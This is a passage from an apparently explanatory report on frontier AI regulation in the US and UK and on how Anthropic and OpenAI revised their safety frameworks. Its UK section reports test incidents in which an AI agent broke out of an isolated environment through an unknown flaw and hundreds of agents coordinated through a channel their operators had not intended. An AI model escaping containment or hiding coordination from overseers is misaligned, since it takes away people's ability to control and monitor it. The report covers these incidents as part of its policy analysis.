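If Larkfield's framework set a threshold of five times as many novices succeeding, and four times as many did, an Illinois auditor would have to pass the company. A verifier under the federal draft could still find the framework itself inadequate.

That judgement would be difficult. Suppose the model brings benefits of $2 billion a year, and an attack made with its help would do $500 billion of damage. If the yearly chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $500 million a year and the model passes, but if the chance is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $5 billion and it fails. With so little evidence on biological weapons, two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and Larkfield would prefer to hire the more optimistic one.

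The draft has some protection against this, because CAISI would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But a verifier could only recommend corrections. Larkfield would have to report what it had done in response, if anything, and the draft sets no fine for declining a recommendation. The Commerce Department could make its own rules on thresholds and methods, which would give the federal government more influence over a framework's content than any of the three states has.

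#### Three years of preemption

In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", a term the bill does not distinguish from preemption. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

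The preemption clause covers the development of every AI model, but the federal duties that would replace state law would apply only to large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trahan's office acknowledged that the clause would displace a Californian law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another Californian law on marking AI-generated content.

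The draft would give developers a year after the law passed to publish a framework, but it sets no similar delay for preemption of state laws. For that year, a company might not have to follow either a state or a federal framework law. Unless Congress renewed them, the federal duties and preemption would both lapse after three years, so the duties might be in force for only two.

#### The FRONTIER Act

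The revised bill gives the government more power over the framework and the model. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Developers would fall into tiers based on their revenue and their AI spending over the previous three years. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need a published framework and a yearly compliance audit. Only those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

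The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. Breaking an emergency order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would make this procedure the government's only lawful way to restrict a model because of such a risk. The procedure includes written reasons and appeals to the courts, which would address much of the Institute for Law & AI's concern about due process.

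The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower, covering state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports that concern catastrophic risk, but it has no expiry date. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing state laws would survive. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $10 million would not need a framework under federal law, and states could not require one in future.

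Several sponsors of the FRONTIER Act presented it as urgent in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor. That month, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

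#### Anthropic asks for more

By then Anthropic had gone well beyond its 2025 proposal. On 10 June 2026 it called on Congress to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The risks covered would include AI that speeds up AI development, biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control.

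In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the proposal, Amodei described legislators as slow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted Trump's voluntary order to become mandatory and thought even stricter rules might be necessary later.

In his November plan, Amodei proposed that the government's power cover the training of models as well as their release. Officials could block risky training runs, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under the 2023 scaling policies, companies decided for themselves when to pause, but Amodei now wanted the government to be able to make a particular developer pause. He still opposed a general pause.

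### Whether SB 53 should be the national standard

SB 53 was an obvious model for Congress because the largest developers already had to follow it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls the law a good first step but argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that it lacks four things:

- **Verification.** No one systematically checks whether companies keep their promises, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.
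- **Standards.** A company could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop a promise by publishing a new version.
- **Updating.** California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct the law. Congress may take years to do so even when everyone agrees on the change.
- **Emergency response.** If a company finds that a model already in use poses a catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk.

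The last objection, from ARI, applies only to a company that never promised safeguards in its framework, because a company that did must apply them. The objection about updating is the strongest reason to ask more of Congress than of a state. A weak federal law that preempted state laws would stop New York or Illinois from trying something better, which a weak California law does not do.

The FRONTIER Act at least partly addresses all four objections, through audits, minimum requirements, regular revision and emergency orders. However, the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, not lower them. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, as Newsom worried when considering SB 1047, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

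ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a commission of House Democrats also rejected the draft as inadequate. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that some in industry opposed it too.

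#### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to follow different rules in each state for the same model. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out the argument that consistent national standards reduce fragmentation and so support innovation. Obernolte and Trahan gave uniformity as one of their reasons, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

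The patchwork of state laws still creates only a small burden for safety frameworks, because the three laws overlap so much that a company can write one framework for all of them. The argument about a patchwork would become stronger if states set conflicting thresholds or required different safeguards for the same risk.

A better argument for a federal rule is that harm from a biological attack or a stolen model would cross state borders, and the federal government has intelligence and weapons experts whom no state can match. But this supports federal duties more than it supports preemption. Congress could set a national minimum and let states add to it, although companies would then lose the uniformity they want.

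CSIS takes a middle position. It regards the states as test beds, where the strictest bills failed and more moderate ones became law, and thinks Congress could build on what worked and then replace the patchwork of state laws. But New York's law and the Illinois audits have yet to take effect, so Congress would be acting before anyone knew whether they improved compliance.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

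Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for instance by imposing costs that only large firms can afford. Sacks had made a similar accusation in October 2025, when he blamed Anthropic for state regulation that he said was harming start-ups.

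The companies' support for regulation makes the charge somewhat plausible. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. The companies also want a particular kind of regulation. OpenAI's federal proposal of June 2026 specified preemption "far more fully" than the methods, thresholds and assessors needed to make the system work, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A law that removed state duties immediately and left the federal tests for later would benefit the companies.

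The charge applies less well to the duties. The federal bills exempt small start-ups, and the strictest audits in the FRONTIER Act apply only to companies with billions in revenue. The power to block training, which Amodei proposed, would apply to Anthropic itself. A compulsory wait could still help the leading companies by slowing a rival that was catching up, so its effect on competition would depend on whether it applied to every developer or only to those at the frontier.

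## Why the United Kingdom still has no frontier AI law, 2024 to 2026

Labour won the British general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do this, and its business secretary had just rejected calls for one. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the Seoul summit, where companies promised to write and follow safety policies, but a developer that breaks those promises still commits no offence in Britain.

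### The bill that did not appear

In August 2023 the Commons technology committee urged the Conservative government to commit that November to a "tightly focused" AI law. The committee calculated that the coming election would otherwise delay any such law until the end of 2025, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The government made no such commitment, and the UK still had no such law at the end of 2025.

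In July 2024 the Labour government set out its planned laws for the coming session of Parliament in its first King's Speech. It promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful AI models, and announced no AI bill. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay, because Kyle now preferred a broader bill that would also cover copyright. This tied a law for a handful of companies to a larger dispute between AI developers and the creative industries. The government did not introduce the bill in that session, and has not introduced it in the new session that opened in 2026.

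Some MPs kept pressing for regulation. In a Commons debate in December 2025, published by Westminster Brief, one warned that if Parliament missed the right moment to regulate AI, it might not get another chance to bring it under control. The Guardian reported in September 2026 that Keir Starmer's government had worked on compulsory testing of models before release, but that the work lapsed when the government ended. This suggests that Whitehall had not always dismissed the idea, though it does not mean the government had decided to adopt it.

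The government publicly explained that it wanted to build expertise before regulating. A government witness said in evidence to a parliamentary committee that it had started by building up the AI Security Institute and would then regulate quickly where things went wrong. The witness also doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit AI. That objection is fair when applied to a statute that prescribes particular tests, but much weaker against a duty to write and follow a safety policy, because the developer can revise the policy as its models change.

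### What the AI Security Institute cannot demand

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards hold. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026). Unlike the EU's AI Office, AISI cannot demand access to a model, so it relies on developers' consent.

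In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stress that AISI "is not a regulator". They write that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, tests its model on novices for one afternoon and finds that it gives them no significant help. AISI repeats the experiment over two weeks and finds that four times as many novices succeed with the model as without it. AISI can tell Larkfield and warn ministers, but it cannot delay the release or make Larkfield repeat its own test or explain the difference. If Larkfield expects a bad result, it can give AISI the model only two days before the launch, or withhold it.

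Access to companies' models was a problem for AISI from the start. In May 2024 the technology committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, according to a press release carried by Wired-Gov. The committee wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. By October 2026 AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks in talks with the companies and the US government to "retain access" for AISI. The talks suggest that ministers did not think this access was secure.

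Under the voluntary arrangement, a company may be more candid with AISI's scientists because they cannot fine it, and AISI can help it fix a weakness before it becomes public. But AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines, which gives it a reason to be careful about publishing results that embarrass them.

### Runaway agents and a cyber bill

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents went beyond their instructions in tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the technology committee, wrote to Narayan to ask which rules required companies to report such incidents and whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient. Her letter was published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

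Three days later, Narayan (2026) described the incidents in another written statement, *Artificial intelligence update*. In one, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel their operators had not intended. Narayan emphasised that the incidents all happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. He also wrote that existing security practices, together with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented them.

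He meant this as reassurance, but it also supports the case for a law. If well-known precautions would have worked, the operators had failed to take them, and a legal duty to keep such promises would have let the state act against any company that had promised to take them. Narayan announced no new duty for developers. He pointed instead to £115 million that the government had committed to AI biosecurity and to a team for responding to AI agent incidents. AISI stopped the relevant tests, published an investigation and began tightening its controls. A law that covered only developers would not have applied to AISI's incident.

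Pressure grew in September, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on the 14th. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wanted a new oversight body with authority over the whole AI supply chain. The body's remit would extend well beyond frontier models, since the committee was also concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

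Narayan sounded less open at the Labour conference that autumn, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought this overstated. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even if Narayan were right about training in Britain, his argument would not apply to models that companies train elsewhere and sell to British users.

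On 12 October Narayan announced that the government would plan for serious incidents involving AI agents, support research into ways of verifying developers' claims, and extend a programme that had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government software. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he told the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The companies had made much the same promise in Seoul, and he had no power to enforce it.

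In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan 2026), he compared the task to factory reform. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until it created an inspectorate in 1833. Narayan concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. With AI, Britain has the experts but has not given them a law to enforce.

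The nearest thing to such a law was an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and energy. The government tabled the amendment late, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it far more broadly, as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. A developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

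Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and it still described the bill as proposed legislation four days later. Even the power that Smith describes would not require companies to publish a safety policy. Ministers could demand tests of a particular company, but the public would have no document against which to judge its conduct.

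### Ten gaps, and how many a safety policy would fill

The business committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The table's second column compares each gap with California's basic statutory duty to write, publish and follow a safety policy.

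| Gap | Would the duty help? |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Partly. Companies would state their own thresholds, but nobody would decide whether these were strict enough |
| 2. No statutory power to obtain access to models | No |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | No, unless Parliament added an outside check, such as the Illinois audit |
| 4. Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Partly. California makes companies cover internal use in their policies |
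| 5. No evidence of safety before release | Partly. A company would have to run the tests it had promised |
| 6. No compulsory incident reporting | No. The US states impose this as a separate duty |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt a model | No. The state could punish a company for breaking its promise to halt, but could not order it to halt |
| 8. Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, such as open weights | Partly. A company could set conditions for publishing weights, and would have to keep to them |
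| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | No. A fine does not compensate victims |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Partly. Breaking the policy would become a breach of the law, which British workers can already report with protection |

The duty would narrow five of the gaps but close none of them. Adding California's requirement for incident reports and Illinois's requirement for audits would at least partly address two more. Parliament would have to follow the EU's example to provide for access to models and the power to halt one, both of which the Commission has.

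The committee did not think any single law would be enough, and it proposed five approaches that might be needed together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is closer to California's failed SB 1047 than to SB 53. Under that duty, Larkfield could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed a weak policy, though a court would still have to decide how much prevention was enough.

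### Would a law cost Britain access to new models?

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's main argument against legislating. He told the BBC that a legal step would be counterproductive if it meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models". *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal duty to test models independently before release. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he said the best models come first from the United States and later from China, and that no single country could pass such a law for itself. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called that week for testing before release to become the norm.

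Reynolds's concern covers two different losses. British customers might get new models late or never, or AISI might lose its early look at them.

The EU offers the best evidence on whether developers would give up customers to avoid regulation. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code of Practice rather than abandon the market. Smith, who shares the government's concern about access, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain.

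Britain has no frontier AI law, so its 7 per cent cannot be the result of one. If stricter European rules explain all of the remaining difference, they affected 4 releases in 100, and the AI Act is only one of those rules. But the figures count a short delay the same as a permanent absence, and four missing models could matter a great deal if they were the four best. Companies also had less to fear before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Still, the figures suggest that a law would be more likely to delay an occasional release in Britain than to cut the country off from new models.

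California is a weaker test because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there, and a company can hardly serve the United States while avoiding its largest state. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so companies could leave it out more easily. But they have already written safety frameworks because of the EU and California laws. If Britain accepted one of those frameworks, compliance would require little more than sending a copy, and companies would seem to have little reason to give up British customers to avoid that.

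Reynolds's argument about access is stronger against laws that require more. A compulsory British test before every release could delay models for weeks, especially if AISI had too few staff. A power to halt dangerous models would, by design, keep those models out of Britain. His argument is therefore reasonable against compulsory testing, but he used it against legislation in general, including laws that would not delay any release.

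The Guardian reported that day that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. The EU's long wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos lends some support to this fear, although the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers. But relying on goodwill has not guaranteed British access either. Some developers appear to have withheld models from the institute in 2024, and the US export control directive of June 2026 cut off British users' access to Mythos and Fable even though Britain had not regulated them. The US government may be a greater threat to British access than the companies are. That would be a stronger reason for caution than the one Reynolds gave, because the Trump administration might resent a British law that the companies could accept.

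Illinois has less than a fifth of Britain's population and has passed a frontier AI law, so his claim that no one country could pass one is wrong as it stands. The companies cannot easily leave their home country, and Illinois largely copied California's law, but Britain could copy it too.

### The G20 plan

The government is seeking international agreement instead. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham told the Labour conference that he would put AI "centre stage" and then develop a "new global code". Narayan has argued that no country can deal with the risks from AI alone, partly because people in any country can download open models. He wants AISI to help shape common technical standards. The business committee would go further and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety.

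An international agreement could bind developers who never sell in Britain but whose models could still harm people there, which a British law cannot do. It would also prevent companies from playing one country off against another. But the G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so either could block a text it disliked. The Trump administration has rejected compulsory reviews at home, so a code it would accept might be no stronger than the Seoul commitments.

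The plan also does not remove the need for legislation. British courts can enforce an international code against a company only if Parliament has made it law. Even if the G20 agreed a strong code at the end of 2027, the government would then have to introduce the bill it promised in 2024.

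## What companies did once the law required a policy, 2025 to 2026

Before 2026, an American AI company could break its own safety policy without breaking any law written for such policies. SB 53 changed that in California on 1 January 2026. In response, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new framework to comply with the law and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. California can fine a company for breaking its compliance framework, but the state would struggle to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

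### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that no other major AI company had yet explained how it would comply with SB 53. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that sabotages its developer's work or escapes control. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

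In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for making transparency practices compulsory, writing that under the law such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, on 24 February 2026, it issued a third version of its voluntary policy, which dropped the earlier commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. In the corresponding passage of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote of the safeguards it thinks every frontier developer needs that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

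The two statements are compatible because SB 53 requires Anthropic to keep publishing a framework and reports on its models, but does not stop it from withdrawing a promise in a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic also withdrew the promise openly and explained why. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

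The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could double the pace of AI progress, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even a leading state could not steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises less than that, committing to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and publish its findings.

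Anthropic still promises to delay its most powerful models if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic needs time to match them. The promise does not cover a close race against at least one rival with weak safety measures, which is when a company would be most tempted to skimp on safety. In 2023 Campos warned that any company could use its rivals' conduct as a reason to continue.

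Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. The second, from October 2024, started from strict safeguards but let the company lower them if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from looser safeguards and will tighten them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

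Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, were at first mostly negative about the change but came to see it more favourably, concluding that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. Although SB 53 does not require it, Anthropic will also hire an outsider about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures.

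The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, however, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund themselves accept that a risk report is a poor substitute for a pause as a signal to governments. A pause would set the company back, so it would show that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release would attract much less attention.

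In April, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months.

### OpenAI writes a second framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document is both the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the longer framework that OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office. OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

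OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers more kinds of harm than its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) but commits the company to less when a model turns out to be dangerous.

| Matter | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
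| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Model at the highest cyber level | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| Model at the next cyber level | Specified standards for security, for preventing misuse and for guarding against a model that acts against its developer's wishes | "Appropriate" safeguards |

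OpenAI describes the highest cyber level in almost the same words in both documents. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has worked out what safeguards such a model needs. But under the legal document, if the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented".

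OpenAI also writes in the legal document that it may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that it would otherwise withhold approval, but the document does not expressly promise to stop training. The process it describes applies to released models and only "in some cases" to models used internally. If OpenAI kept training a model at the highest cyber level, California's Attorney General could more easily show a breach of the Preparedness Framework than of the document OpenAI has designated for SB 53.

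### Does the law reward vague promises?

If the law requires Larkfield, the imaginary developer, to comply with its own policy, its lawyers have a reason to avoid precise promises, because vague ones are harder to break. If Larkfield still wants credit for promising to stop training until its safeguards work, it can put that promise in a voluntary policy, which customers will see but the state will have difficulty enforcing.

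OpenAI's two frameworks fit this account quite well. In the legal document, the company kept its precise definitions of dangerous ability but made its response less specific than in the Preparedness Framework, which lists particular safeguards for particular levels. Under the legal document, OpenAI will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which makes a wrong decision hard to prove. It also "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it could consult nobody without breaking its commitment.

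Anthropic's revision is weaker evidence for this account. The company had already said publicly that its scaling policy was voluntary and that a separate document would meet SB 53's requirements. So by its own description, it would not have risked a fine under SB 53 if it had left its promise to pause in the scaling policy and later broken it. It blamed competition for the change. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

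Companies had also loosened their policies before SB 53 took effect, which suggests that a company will relax an inconvenient promise even when nobody can fine it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and admitted several small lapses. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the sample tasks in the policy without formally amending it. It concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make the policy more flexible, and it extended the time allowed between rounds of tests from three months to six. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* alleged that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, about safeguards for its ASL-4 level, when it released Claude 4 Opus.

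The standard reply to the worry about vagueness is that a law listing what a policy must cover sets a minimum. Larkfield cannot leave biological weapons out of its framework if the law requires it to cover them. The revised documents support this. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the main risks in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. The EU's Code of Practice then made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, and OpenAI included it in its compliance document. Anthropic left cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons out of the third version of its voluntary policy, but its compliance framework covers them.

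But the minimum can be very low. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets out no tiers for it in the public document, although the Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. The AI Office may have received these tiers in the full version. OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing before release. This suggests that legislators can get a company to write about a risk more easily than they can get it to commit to a response.

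A company that divides its promises in this way may at least keep the stronger ones public. If SB 53 applied to everything a company published about safety, OpenAI might have deleted its promise to halt development instead of leaving it in the voluntary framework. Outsiders can still cite that promise when they criticise OpenAI, even if the Attorney General cannot rely on it alone.

### How the policies score

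The most detailed scoring of company policies dates from December 2025, before either company's 2026 revisions. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria, grouped under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They explained each of the 780 scores with quotations from the policy. The criteria came from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which earlier work led by Siméon Campos had adapted to AI. Campos, who was also one of the scorers, had criticised the first scaling policies in 2023.

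Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It was 54 per cent.

| Part of the policy | Median score | Score for copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
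| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the widest gap, probably because companies can borrow methods from older industries. Yet seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail an executive responsible for risk. A law could require these things without going beyond what at least one developer already does. Analysing risk is harder, since a combination of the best practices scored only 39 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, the omission Campos had criticised in 2023.

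The totals are low partly because of the standard chosen. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. The comparison between companies is more useful than the totals because it shows which improvements are already practical. The scores measure whether a company has written a commitment down, so its conduct could be better or worse than its score suggests.

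### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Evidence about what companies do is scarcer, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

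The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before using such a model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing the model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied.

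OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The Preparedness Framework mentions long-range autonomy in the column that explains the risk, but not in the next column, which lists the safeguards. OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards were always necessary. The April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already treated cyber capability as the trigger for safeguards against misalignment, so the Midas Project's reading predated the complaint. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

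Even on OpenAI's reading, it was uncertain whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement, and wrote in the system card that it lacked robust tests for this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also acknowledged that it monitored internal use after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards against such risks. If the policy did require the safeguards, OpenAI's account suggests that the company did not yet have all of them.

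OpenAI could probably have avoided the complaint by amending its framework before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Stelling and colleagues had noted two months earlier that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. A court would have to decide whether an ambiguous promise means what the company intended, which would make ambiguity a defence, or what an ordinary reader would understand. The complaint could not take the same form against the framework that OpenAI published in May, which does not link safeguards against misalignment to a particular level of cyber ability. OpenAI presented that framework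 as explaining how it complies with several laws, and the announcement does not connect it with the complaint.

### OpenAI slows down

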